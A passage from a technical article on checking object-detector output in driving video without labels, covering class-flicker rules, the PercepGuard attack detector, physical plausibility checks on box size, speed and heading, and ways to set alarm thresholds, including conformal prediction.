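| No change of class | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cyclist, or pedestrian within 40 pixels | Fails on confidence | Passes | Passes |
| Same class in four of five frames, moving window | Fails, but passes if gaps don't count | Passes | Fails |
| At least 90% of earlier confidence | Fails | Passes | Passes |
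| Cyclist and pedestrian merged | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The four-of-five rule is probably the best starting point for testing a detector on recordings, because it separates brief flicker from lasting changes. Counting the brief changes separately is also useful, because they may affect the rest of the system.

### Changes that are not errors

Sometimes an object's class really changes. A cyclist who gets off and pushes the bicycle becomes a pedestrian under most definitions. Dismounting takes at least a second or so, the rider slows down first, and the new class lasts. The KITTI cyclist's class changes to pedestrian and back within 0.08 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to dismount and remount.

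A check can accept a change between cyclist and pedestrian if the object was moving slowly and the new class lasts for at least a second. However, it will then also miss cases where the detector permanently misclassifies a slow cyclist. An engineer who has the video can review the accepted changes separately, and there should be few of them.

A change from "unknown" to a specific class is usually an improvement, because the detector gets a better view as the object approaches. The check should allow this change but not a return to "unknown" while the view is still good. The Tempe data would fail this version of the check too, because the software changed the class back to "other" several times as the vehicle approached.

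Ambiguous class definitions cause another kind of false alarm. The woman in Tempe was on foot with a bicycle beside her. NTSB calls her a pedestrian, but "bicycle" correctly described part of what the sensors measured. If a detector alternates between pedestrian and bicycle for such an object, its training labels may not have followed a consistent rule for these cases. The alternation can still harm path prediction, but the remedy might be a clearer labelling rule.

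Datasets also differ in how they box cyclists. KITTI's cyclist class puts the rider and bicycle in one box, while other datasets use a separate box for each. The separate boxes overlap heavily and move together, so a tracker that links boxes regardless of class can easily jump from one to the other. The check then reports that a person has become a bicycle, although the detector labelled both correctly. Merging the two boxes before tracking avoids this. The program can class the merged object as a cyclist and keep both original classes in the record.

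In the KITTI example, the pedestrian inside the cyclist's box could be someone standing behind the bicycle, or the rider reported a second time. The coordinates fit both explanations, but a person could settle this by looking at the image. If the pedestrian is the rider, the detector reported only the rider in frame 4, as a pedestrian, rather than losing the cyclist.

### Comparing class with movement

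All these checks pass if the detector gives an object the same wrong class in every frame. To find such an error without labels, the monitor needs other evidence of what the object is, such as the movement and shape of its box over the track. Cars and pedestrians have boxes of different shapes, and they also move differently in the image. A car ahead on a fast road stays near the middle, while a pedestrian on the pavement drifts towards the edge as the camera vehicle approaches.

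*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) uses this evidence in PercepGuard, a system designed to detect attacks in which someone places or projects a pattern on a car so that a detector classifies it as a person. PercepGuard predicts an object's class from its track alone, without using the image. For each frame, it feeds the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, and the box's height and width, into a small recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of the earlier frames. If the network's prediction differs from the detector's class, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

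Man and colleagues trained the network on labelled tracks from Berkeley DeepDrive, using five classes: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. PercepGuard therefore needs labels for training, but not for checking new videos. They tested it on boxes from the YOLOv3 detector. Without an attack, PercepGuard's class differed from the true class in 5% of cases, which they report as the false-alarm rate. In the CARLA simulator, the rate was 8%.

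The PercepGuard paper reports that accuracy levelled off after four or five frames and notes that five frames last 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But the videos in both datasets have only five frames per second, so five frames cover nearly a second of movement. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, so PercepGuard might need more frames to recognise it at 30 frames per second.

The next table gives the share of successful attacks that PercepGuard detected. In every case the attacker tried to make a detector classify a car as a person. An "evading" attacker also tried to change the boxes so that PercepGuard would not detect the attack. Patch sizes are in pixels, for a 416 × 416 image.

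| Attack | Dataset | Information besides the boxes | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, not evading | Berkeley DeepDrive | None | 99.6% to 100% |
| Evading, 20 × 20 patch | Berkeley DeepDrive | None | 98.7% |
| Evading, 60 × 60 patch | Berkeley DeepDrive | None | 85.7% |
| Evading, 60 × 60 patch | CARLA | Own speed and relative speed | 99.4% |
| Same, with false readings for own speed | CARLA | Own speed and relative speed | 85.3% |
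| Evading, pattern on everything except the sky | Berkeley DeepDrive | None | 42.4% |
| Same | CARLA | Own speed and relative speed | 96.9% |

The ego vehicle's speed helps PercepGuard check an object's class because a box shows only relative movement. If two cars drive at the same speed, the one in front hardly moves in the image. That would also fit a person standing in front of a parked vehicle, so an attacker only has to make the box tall and narrow for the car to pass as a pedestrian. Given an ego-vehicle speed of 40 miles per hour, PercepGuard can rule out a pedestrian, because nobody on foot could stay the same distance ahead.

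The table probably overstates this benefit, because the results with speeds come from the simulator and the results without them come from real video. In the simulator, adding the speeds barely changed the false-alarm rate when there was no attack.

Man and colleagues also drove behind a truck with a large monitor mounted on its back, and in other tests projected images onto the truck. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at about 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

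These detection rates are less informative about ordinary detector errors. Cars and people differ greatly in movement and shape, but a truck mislabeled as a bus may produce almost the same track as a real bus. Man and colleagues argue that broad categories are enough for safety and that cars, buses and trucks could all count as vehicles. That would reduce false alarms, but PercepGuard would then miss any confusion among those three classes. Man and colleagues did not report how many of YOLOv3's natural misclassifications PercepGuard found.

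The false-alarm rate is also a bigger problem when nobody is attacking. Suppose the detector gives 1% of tracks a lasting wrong class, and PercepGuard catches 99% of these while raising false alarms on 5% of the others. Only about one alarm in six would come from a real error. In practice the proportion could be even lower. Man and colleagues linked YOLOv3's boxes by matching them to human-drawn boxes, so their tracks probably contained few identity switches. When they trained the network in the simulator and tested it on real video, false alarms rose to 17%. They suggest retraining with local data before using PercepGuard in another country, since driving on the other side of the road changes where objects appear.

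PercepGuard might still be useful for ranking tracks for review, especially if it reports how inconsistent the movement is with the class. For a few obvious contradictions, a handwritten check would be easier to explain. For example, if a detected stop sign stays the same distance ahead of a moving car, either the detection is wrong or the sign is a picture on the back of a truck.

Later work has concentrated on attacks. PercepGuard assumes that the track shows the object's real movement, but an attacker can also shift the boxes so that the tracker follows a false path. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by estimating the object's components and using them to check its class. It reports that attackers who know about this defence need changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several kinds of reasoning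 to detect misclassification and is designed to run fast enough for a moving vehicle.

Ordinary tracking errors can create the same weakness without an attacker. If the tracker assigns a pedestrian's tracking number to a car, the track combines the movement of both, and PercepGuard may raise an alarm even though the detector classified each correctly. Evidence from an object's parts depends less on the track, because wheels and legs are visible in a single frame, at least when the object is close enough.

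## Checking that size, position and speed are physically possible

A detector can find a pedestrian in every frame and classify her correctly, yet draw boxes that imply she shrank by half or moved five metres in a tenth of a second. Geometry and motion checks are meant to catch such boxes. The physics is simple, but boxes jitter from frame to frame, often by more than the object's real change in size or position, so a check has to compare the right quantity over a long enough time.

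### Why a box grows as an object approaches

The pinhole model treats a camera as a dark chamber with a tiny hole, through which light travels in straight lines. An object and its image then form two similar triangles, so:

h = f × H / Z

Here h is the object's height in the image in pixels, H is its real height and Z is its distance, both in metres. The focal length f, in pixels, depends only on the lens and the image resolution. With a focal length of 720 pixels, close to that of KITTI's cameras, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away appears 720 × 1.7 / 20 ≈ 61 pixels tall.

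Height is therefore proportional to 1/distance. Width is too, so area is proportional to 1/distance². The table shows what happens in video at 25 frames per second if the camera and this pedestrian approach each other at 10 metres per second.

| Frames later | Distance | Height | Growth in height | Growth in area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 m | 61.2 px | – | – |
| 1 | 19.6 m | 62.4 px | 1.2 px (2%) | 4% |
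| 10 | 16 m | 76.5 px | 15.3 px (25%) | 56% |
| 25 | 10 m | 122.4 px | 61.2 px (100%) | 300% |

The rate of growth also gives the time to contact, which is how long the object would take to reach the camera at its current closing speed V. The product h × Z equals f × H, which doesn't change, so its rate of change is zero:

(growth rate of h) × Z − h × V = 0

Rearranging gives:

time to contact = Z / V = h / (growth rate of h)

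In the example, the height at first grows by 30.6 pixels per second. Dividing the initial height of 61.2 pixels by this rate gives 2 seconds, the same as 20 metres divided by 10 metres per second. The focal length and real height cancel out, so the formula works with an uncalibrated camera and for a child as well as an adult. Psychologists studied time to contact before computer scientists did. *Binary TTC* (2021) cites early work by Lee suggesting that it is enough for a driver to decide when to brake.

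### Why one frame is too short

By the same formula, the fractional growth in a box's height between frames is roughly the time between frames divided by the time to contact. This is 0.04 / 2 = 2% in the example, and only 0.5% if contact is eight seconds away.

Box noise can easily hide 2% growth from one frame to the next, but 25% growth over ten frames stands out clearly. *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP* (2026) gives figures for ground-truth person boxes in PoseTrack18, a video dataset. The size of a box (the square root of its area) changes by a median of 0.97% between consecutive frames, and one change in twenty exceeds 8.1%. Some of this is real, since people bend and swing their arms, but a detector's boxes are probably noisier than the ground truth.

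*Edge Computing for Real-Time Near-Crash Detection for Smart Transportation Applications* (Ke, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that finds near-crashes in dashcam video. In early experiments, an object's box was sometimes larger in the earlier of two frames. The system therefore fits a straight line to the box's heights over 10 to 15 frames, about half a second, and uses the slope as the growth rate.

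If the errors in the measured heights are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the error in the change over one frame has a standard deviation of 2.8 pixels, more than twice the growth of 1.2 pixels. Fitting a line through 11 frames reduces the error in the growth rate to 0.19 pixels per frame, compared with an average growth of 1.5 pixels per frame.

Height rises faster as the object gets closer, so a straight line doesn't quite fit. In the example, dividing the last of the 11 heights by the fitted slope gives 2.0 seconds to contact when only 1.6 remain. Fitting a line to 1/h avoids this error, because at a constant closing speed 1/h falls in a straight line and reaches zero at contact.

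Averaging also helps less if errors persist. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) simulates detector errors as an offset that lasts for many frames, plus smaller jitter in each frame. The offset has a 5% to 20% chance per frame of switching to another value. A constant offset largely cancels when a check compares two heights, but a switch looks like growth or shrinkage. Even at 5%, about 40% of ten-frame windows would contain a switch. These rates are simulation settings, so real detectors may switch less often.

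The car on the left of the six-frame KITTI sequence shows how noise causes a false alarm. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use Requirement 13, that the boxes of cars never expand, to describe scenes in which every other car drives in the same direction as the ego vehicle and at least as fast.

| Car 1 | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
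| Width (px) | 162 | 156 | 162 | 160 | 164 | 164 |
| Height (px) | 136 | 131 | 128 | 127 | 126 | 124 |
| Area (px²) | 22,032 | 20,436 | 20,736 | 20,320 | 20,664 | 20,336 |

The area rises by 1.5% between frames 1 and 2, so the sequence fails. It would pass the same check on height, which falls in every frame, by 9% in total. The car is probably getting farther away, as required, and a 6-pixel change in width caused the violation. Allowing area to grow by 2% would also let this sequence pass, but a check that compared only neighbouring frames would then accept an approaching car four seconds from contact.

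The edges of the box also show whether it moved or only changed size. Between frames 1 and 2, the left edge moved 3 pixels left and the right edge 3 pixels right, so the box got wider without moving sideways. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at*, use this distinction in a system that watches for unusual events from the air. Box jitter had given a parked pickup an apparent speed of 6.21 pixels per second, so they now count only motion that opposite edges share. After this correction, the system lost the only staged event it had reported on one test flight, because a later stage had been learning normal behaviour from the false motion.

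Engineers can also measure jitter directly. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) measures how much boxes shake around the ground truth, which requires labels. Chen and colleagues avoid labels by splitting the movement of a box's centre and size into slow and fast components and treating the fast ones as jitter. *Uncovering the Blind Spots of OKS-mAP* compares body joints with their median position over the current frame and the four before it. Applying this measure to boxes would count steady motion as jitter, because the median of five steadily changing positions is the position two frames earlier. Subtracting the predicted motion first would fix this.

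### Evidence that an object is approaching

An object's box should grow as the object approaches. Checking this requires evidence of the approach that doesn't come from the box, because a check that infers the approach from the box's growth can never fail.

Estimated depth can also make the check circular, though less obviously. *MonoPRIO* (2026) builds on a detector that locates objects in three dimensions from a single image and calculates one of its depth estimates as focal length × predicted real height / box height. If the box is 10% too short, this depth comes out 11% too large, and the real height calculated from the two still matches the prediction exactly. Depth from a network that doesn't use the box is better evidence, although it relies on the same image and may have a related error.

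The ego vehicle's speed can be used to predict how the box around a stationary object should change in size. If the vehicle drives at 10 metres per second towards a parked car 20 metres ahead, the car's box should grow by 25% in ten frames. Ego speed alone isn't enough to make this prediction for a moving car, because that car may be keeping its distance.

Radar and some lidars measure closing speed directly through the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it reflects off a moving object. *AevaScenes* (2026) is a dataset recorded with this kind of lidar. Its simplest detection method subtracts the ego vehicle's movement and treats any point with a remaining speed above 0.7 metres per second as part of a moving object. *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026) estimates the speeds of 199,253 vehicles from radar, and 82.3%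 of the estimates are within 2 metres per second of the true value.

An error of 2 metres per second is tolerable when an object 20 metres away is closing at 10 metres per second. Its box should then grow by between 19% and 32% over ten frames, so growth of only 5% would clearly be wrong. At a closing speed of 1 metre per second, the same error could make an approaching object appear to be moving away. The check should therefore cover only objects whose closing speed is well above the sensor's error.

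### When a correct box does not grow

Boxes cut off by the image border are the most common exception for nearby objects. Suppose a camera 1.65 metres above a flat road points straight ahead and produces an image 375 pixels tall. A pedestrian's feet leave the bottom of the image at about 6 metres. As the pedestrian gets dangerously close, the head hardly moves in the image because it is almost level with the camera, so the box stays about 190 to 200 pixels tall. A check on growth therefore has to skip boxes that touch a border.

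Ke and colleagues point out that when an oncoming car leaves through the side of the image, its height increases while its width decreases. Height alone would suggest an imminent collision, even though the car is about to pass safely. Their system therefore reports a near-crash only if both height and width are growing, with a stricter limit for height.

They prefer height because width depends on the viewing angle. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide looks 60% narrower when it turns from side-on to head-on, which can hide the fact that it has come much closer. A pedestrian's width also changes with every step. Height is steadier, but not constant. If the pedestrian at 20 metres bends down until she is 1 metre tall, the height of her box shrinks from 61 to 36 pixels.

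Partial occlusion can shorten a box too. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, some detectors draw a box around the visible part and others estimate the whole body. If a detector switches between the two, the box changes size abruptly, and whether that is an error depends on the labelling rule the detector learned. The check can skip boxes that overlap a nearer detected object.

When another sensor supplies the distance, an engineer can rearrange the pinhole formula to check the object's implied real height, H = h × Z / f. This height should stay nearly constant along a track and suit the object's class. However, the limits on height have to match the way the software measures it. In *Comparing Monocular and Multi-View 3D Pedestrian Reconstruction Strategies for Urban Intersection Sensing*, Mariani, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) estimated pedestrians' heights from street cameras. The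 median was 1.33 metres with one camera and 1.44 metres with several, compared with US averages of 1.75 metres for men and 1.61 metres for women.

They attribute the single-camera result to the difficulty of judging scale at a distance. But both shortfalls are probably partly due to the measurement, which runs from facial points to the ankles and leaves out the top of the head and the feet. A rule that adults must be at least 1.5 metres tall would have flagged most of these people.

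### Overlap between successive boxes

If frames are close enough in time, an object's box should overlap its earlier box. PerceMon's smoothness check applies this to neighbouring frames. Under Hekmatnejad and colleagues' Requirement 16, a new car's first box must overlap its boxes in the next three frames by at least 10%. They present it as a test of whether the frame rate is high enough, and the rate it needs can be calculated.

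Suppose an object of width W crosses the view at speed v. Its movement in the image and the width of its box both shrink with distance, so distance cancels out. After n frames at a rate of r frames per second, the share of the box that still overlaps is:

1 − n × v / (r × W)

For three frames and a 10% overlap, the minimum frame rate is 3.3 × v / W. A pedestrian half a metre wide who walks at 1.5 metres per second needs 10 frames per second. A car 4.5 metres long that crosses at 15 metres per second needs 11.

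Rotating the camera shifts everything near the middle of the image by about the focal length times the angle turned, in radians, regardless of distance. A vehicle turning at 30 degrees per second shifts the image by 377 pixels per second, or 15 pixels per frame at 25 frames per second. The table shows how much of a box still overlaps its previous position after one frame.

| Situation | 25 frames/s | 10 frames/s | 2 frames/s |
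| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian walks across at 1.5 m/s | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| Cyclist (1.8 m long) crosses at 5 m/s | 89% | 72% | 0% |
| Car crosses at 15 m/s | 87% | 67% | 0% |
| Camera turns, pedestrian stands 20 m away | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera turns, car stands side-on 20 m away | 91% | 77% | 0% |

Even at 25 frames per second, a standing pedestrian would fail a 30% limit while the vehicle turned at a junction. The check should therefore correct for the camera's rotation before it compares boxes. A gyroscope can measure the rotation, or software can estimate it from the background. Venkat and Anjali track points across the image and calculate the mapping that best aligns one frame with the next. Bumps matter too, because tilting the camera by one degree moves the image by 13 pixels.

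Camera motion that hasn't been corrected for may also lower the overlap between an object's boxes in successive frames. *Harnessing Meta-Learning for Controllable Full-Frame Video Stabilization* (2025) uses this overlap to judge how well software has steadied a shaky video. The overlap also falls when the detector's boxes jitter, so a low value could come from either cause.

A tighter check compares the new box with a predicted one. Geng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PTC-IoU*, take an object's boxes from the two previous frames and repeat the change in position and size to predict the next box. They score the match as:

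IoU^0.7 × exp(−0.3 × d² / e²)

Here d is the distance between the centres of the predicted and detected boxes, and e is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that contains both. A perfect match scores 1.

Predicting from only two frames can repeat noise as if it were motion. For car 1 in frame 2 of the KITTI sequence, the predicted box has an IoU of 0.81 with the detected one, compared with 0.82 for the frame-1 box reused unchanged. The car's box had narrowed by 6 pixels between frames 0 and 1, and the prediction wrongly continued the narrowing.

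Geng and colleagues combine this score with two others, which measure whether detections persist and whether each has one clear match in the previous frame. They use the combined score to choose which 30% of frames to send to a stronger detector. The table gives the average precision of the final detections, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the ground truth is at least 0.7.

| Dataset | 30% chosen at random | 30% chosen by PTC-IoU | All frames sent |
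| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UA-DETRAC, roadside cameras | 0.670 | 0.680 | 0.748 |
| UAVDT, aerial cameras | 0.184 | 0.214 | 0.336 |
| MOT17, pedestrians | 0.290 | 0.313 | 0.380 |

The score finds frames that benefit from a better detector, but its advantage over random choice is modest, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from position and size. On the aerial videos, the better of two neural networks trained for the same job reached 0.227. Geng and colleagues attribute the weaker result there to fast camera motion, which breaks their assumption that objects move smoothly. They also warn that persistent errors can score highly. For example, a box that is always 30% too wide still moves smoothly.

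### Speed and acceleration in metres

A speed limit in metres per second can be the same for near and distant objects, unlike a limit in pixels, but checking it requires the object's distance. If we estimate that distance from the height of the box, a one-pixel error in the height changes the estimate for the 1.7-metre pedestrian by 0.33 metres at 20 metres and by 1.3 metres at 40 metres.

Calculating speed magnifies these errors, and calculating acceleration magnifies them further. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation s, and T is the time between positions, the standard deviation of the error is √2 × s / T for a speed calculated from two positions and √6 × s / T² for an acceleration calculated from three. The table uses s = 0.3 metres.

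| Time between positions | Error in speed | Error in acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 s (one frame) | 10.6 m/s | 459 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 0.85 m/s | 2.9 m/s² |
| 1 s | 0.42 m/s | 0.7 m/s² |

Car 1 shows the problem. Its box height changes by only 5 pixels and then 3 over the first three frames. If the car is 1.5 metres tall, those heights put it 7.94, 8.24 and 8.44 metres away. Its speed away from the camera would then fall from 7.6 to 4.8 metres per second in 0.04 seconds. That is a deceleration of about 69 metres per second squared, or seven times gravity, while a car on a dry road can brake at about one times gravity.

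A higher frame rate therefore helps the overlap check but makes frame-by-frame speeds noisier. A speed check works better over an interval fixed in seconds, whatever the frame rate. Over a long interval, it can miss a box that is out of place for a single frame, so the overlap check or a generous limit on jumps should run alongside it.

Mariani and colleagues tested a speed limit without ground truth by counting pedestrian speeds above 12.4 metres per second, which they give as the fastest sprint speed ever recorded.

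| Method | Single-frame speeds above the limit | Tracks with a median speed above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One camera | 1.36% | 1.52% |
| Several cameras | 4.05% | 0.11% (1 of 878) |

Using each track's median speed removed nearly all the violations for the method with several cameras, so its errors were mostly brief. It didn't help the single-camera method, where whole tracks were too fast. Mariani and colleagues attribute this to identity switches and unstable depth estimates. A switch creates only one or two wrong speeds, so it could push the median above the limit only in a very short track. Unstable depth therefore probably explains most of the longer tracks that were too fast. The comparison also favours the method with several cameras because it kept only people it could match between views.

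The limit is far above the typical speeds in the study, which were 1.3 to 1.5 metres per second, so a box error that made a walking person appear to run at 8 metres per second would pass. A lower limit would catch more errors but would also flag people who really are running.

An object's position relative to the camera also changes when the camera moves. The right-hand pedestrian in the KITTI sequence moves 60 pixels in three frames. If this person is 1.7 metres tall and stays about 6 metres away, that is roughly half a metre in 0.12 seconds, or more than 4 metres per second. But Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that the camera was moving in the same direction as the pedestrian and faster. The program therefore has to convert positions to fixed coordinates on the ground before it applies a limit for walking or running speed.

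For cars, tyre grip limits acceleration. Braking and cornering share the available grip, so their combined acceleration must stay within a "friction circle", roughly 8 to 10 metres per second squared on a dry road. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this limit to generated traffic, along with limits on sideways speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). In one type of manoeuvre, 98.3% of the training trajectories met the jerk limit, but only 76.6% of the generated ones did. The paper partly attributes the difference to small errors in velocity, which calculating jerk amplifies. Jerk is therefore a poor check on detector output unless the tracks are very smooth.

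Even ground-truth tracks can exceed physical limits. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested the ground truth of Argoverse 2, a driving dataset. Only 0.6% of time steps exceeded the acceleration limit, but 11.9% of trajectories contained at least one such step. For curvature, which measures how sharply a path bends, the figures were 9.4% and 25.2%.

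Timing errors also cause false speeds. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that 22.8% of trajectories in the older Argoverse 1 did not match the stated sampling rate. Some trajectories labelled as 5 seconds long lasted up to 25.6 seconds. A program that counted frames instead of reading timestamps would overestimate those objects' speeds by a factor of up to about five. The paper also found unstable ego-vehicle speeds at the start and end of some Argoverse 2 recordings, which would affect any check that relies on ego speed.

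### Agreement between heading and movement

Detectors that place boxes in three dimensions usually report a heading, which ordinary bounding boxes lack. This heading can be compared with the object's direction of motion, since a car should move roughly in the direction it faces. The check should exclude pedestrians because they can step sideways.

A car has to travel far enough for its direction to be clear. With a position error of 0.3 metres at each end, the measured direction can easily be wrong by 40 degrees after half a metre of travel, but only by about 5 degrees after 5 metres. Covering 5 metres takes half a second at 10 metres per second and 2.5 seconds at 2 metres per second.

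*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes a system that compares an object's movement in the half-second steps before and after the current frame. It accepts a velocity only if both steps are negligible or point the same way. This is a useful safeguard against identity switches, which usually produce one large step that the other doesn't match. However, the system takes a moving object's heading from the direction of its track, so checking its headings against its tracks would be circular. Checking box growth against a depth estimate based on box height has the same problem.

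A detector can get a car's heading wrong by 180 degrees because the front and back can look alike, so this error needs its own rule. A car that appears to move backwards at 1 metre per second may be reversing into a parking space, but at 15 metres per second the heading is almost certainly wrong. A parked car has no movement to compare with its heading. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* assumes that a parked car faces the direction of traffic on its side of the road. This is usually true, but a heading that points the other way isn't proof of an error.

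The heading also can't change too quickly. A car driving at 5 metres per second on its tightest possible circle, with a radius of 5 metres, rotates by 57 degrees per second. That is 2.3 degrees per frame at 25 frames per second, or 29 degrees per frame at 2 frames per second. At 20 metres per second, tyre grip lowers the limit to about 23 degrees per second. If the program measures headings relative to the ego vehicle, every parked car appears to rotate at 30 degrees per second when the ego vehicle turns at that rate, so this check also needs fixed coordinates.

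A second sensor can test position, size and heading together. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) calculates the radar points that a network's predicted vehicle should produce and compares them with the points the radar recorded. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. The method works on single frames, so identity switches can't cause violations. It can also reveal a box that is two metres out of place in every frame, an error that checks on smooth movement would miss.

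## Setting thresholds and telling real errors from false alarms

Someone had to choose every limit in the checks so far, such as the 40 pixels in the cyclist formula and the 30% in PerceMon's smoothness check. A tighter limit catches more detector errors but also flags more correct tracks. An engineer can base the limit on physics, the spread of values in trusted tracks, or a small labelled sample. People then need to review some of the violations to see how many are real errors.

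### Where to get a threshold

A physical limit, such as the sprint speed of 12.4 metres per second for pedestrians, can be set without labels. But the check estimates a person's speed from boxes, so the engineer has to allow for measurement error. For positions half a second apart, the error in speed is 0.85 metres per second, as estimated in the previous section. Adding three times that error raises the limit to about 15 metres per second. The check will then rarely flag a correct track, but it will miss more errors than with the original limit. It also depends on a correct conversion from pixels to metres.

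Trusted tracks give tighter limits. The engineer measures the same quantity at every step of many hand-labelled tracks and picks a value that very few steps exceed. In the PoseTrack18 labels, 5% of changes in box size exceed 8.1%. If correct detections varied as much as these labels, a limit of 8.1% would flag 45,000 of them an hour with ten objects in view at 25 frames per second. A limit that only one step in 10,000 exceeds would flag 90 an hour, but estimating it takes tens of thousands of labelled steps.

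*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes Fixy, a tool that automates this approach. The user chooses features such as box volume, and Fixy estimates their distributions from existing labels and ranks new data by how likely it is to contain an error. This assumes that correct detections vary as much as the labels do, but they probably vary more, because annotation software often interpolates boxes between frames, which makes the labels smoother than detector output.

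An engineer could set a threshold without labels by using the spread in the detector's own tracks and flagging the most extreme 0.1%. This finds the worst cases with little effort, but it doesn't measure how good the detector is, because it would flag 0.1% of a perfect detector's output too.

To set a threshold from a labelled sample, people mark which of the detector's tracks contain errors, and the engineer picks the threshold that best separates those tracks from the rest. The choice depends on how harmful missed errors and false alarms are. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for setting the threshold of a monitor that recognises when a simulated robot reaches a goal. The threshold with the highest F1 score had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.83. A threshold chosen to favour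 recall raised recall to 0.93 but lowered precision to 0.79.

A threshold that suits one detector may not suit another. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two small detectors on 4,306 images and raised an alarm whenever a box had a confidence of at least 0.5. One detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. To miss at most 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42. A check that covers only objects with confidence above 0.8 could therefore cover far more or far fewer objects after a detector update, so the engineer should set the check's thresholds again after each update.

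### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a labelled sample into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming any particular distribution of the data. To limit false alarms, the engineer collects n tracks that people have confirmed as correct and gives each a score, such as its largest jump between frames. After sorting the scores from smallest to largest, the engineer uses the k-th as the threshold, where:

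k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

Here α is the share of correct tracks that the check may flag. With 99 tracks and α = 5%, k is 95. If a new correct track resembles the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

Strict targets need large samples. For α = 0.1%, the engineer needs at least 999 correct tracks. With exactly 999, the threshold is the largest score among them, so one mislabelled track can make it too high. The guarantee holds only on average over the samples the engineer might have drawn. With 99 tracks and a 5% target, the false-alarm rate for a particular sample can easily be from 2% to 10%.

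The same method can limit missed errors instead, but it then needs a sample of known errors, which are much rarer than correct tracks. If 1% of tracks contain an error, finding 100 errors means labelling about 10,000 tracks. Sandireddy had plenty of images of fire or smoke and used them to limit misses. Over 200 random splits of the data, the average miss rate met all three targets (10%, 5% and 1%) for both detectors. At the 5% target, between 1.2% and 3.0% of images without fire or smoke raised an alarm. At the 1% target, between 6.7% and 21.9% did, partly because the detectors had produced no box for some fires, which no threshold could recover.

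A threshold can meet its target overall but miss it for some kinds of cases. At the 5% target, Sandireddy's detectors found 99% of the images with both fire and smoke but only about 91% of those with smoke alone. Similarly, a check calibrated on all road users could meet its target because cars are easy, yet flag far too many correctly detected cyclists. Separate thresholds for each class would fix this, but each class would need its own calibration sample.

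### Why neighbouring frames weaken the guarantee

The argument about places in the order assumes the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Successive frames are not exchangeable. If a box is 10 pixels too wide in one frame, it is probably too wide in the next, so 1,000 frames of one parked car contain much less information than 1,000 frames of different cars.

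In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) simulated errors that each share some of their random parts with the t errors before them. They set a threshold meant to keep 90% of new values below it. Fewer than 90% stayed below, and the shortfall appeared to grow in proportion to t / n, where n is the number of calibration points. They also proved a limit of this form on the shortfall for a wider class of processes. If errors persist for about 25 frames, t / n is 1/40 for a sample of 1,000 successive frames and 1/600 for 15,000.

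That is reassuring for short-lived dependence, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) likewise concludes that the loss is very mild when dependence is weak and conditions stay the same. But conditions on the road change. Rain, a dirty lens or a narrow street can affect a whole recording, and more frames from a dry motorway don't help the engineer estimate how boxes jitter in the rain. A partial remedy, from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), is to give less weight to calibration data that differ more from the new case, though the engineer has to choose those weights in advance.

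Calibrating on whole tracks or recordings instead of frames avoids much of the problem. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) does this for a monitor of robot actions. Each successful run supplies one score, and this guarantees a limit on the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. According to the paper, the monitor isn't guaranteed to detect failures, or to avoid false alarms when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. For object tracks, one recording may be a better unit than one track, since a bump in the road jolts every box in view at once. But an engineer with 5,000 tracks may have only 40 recordings, which is too few for a strict false-alarm target.

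### How many alarms are real

Ten objects tracked at 25 frames per second produce 10 × 25 × 3,600 = 900,000 object-frames an hour. A check that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 900 false alarms. If a person needs 20 seconds to judge each alarm, one hour of video takes five hours to review. Reducing this to one false alarm an hour would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a million object-frames.

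The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the detector makes errors. The table shows how many alarms a check would raise in 10,000 cases if it fired on 60% of errors and 0.5% of correct cases.

| Cases with an error | Real errors flagged | Correct cases flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 300 | 48 | 86% |
| 1% | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 50 | 11% |

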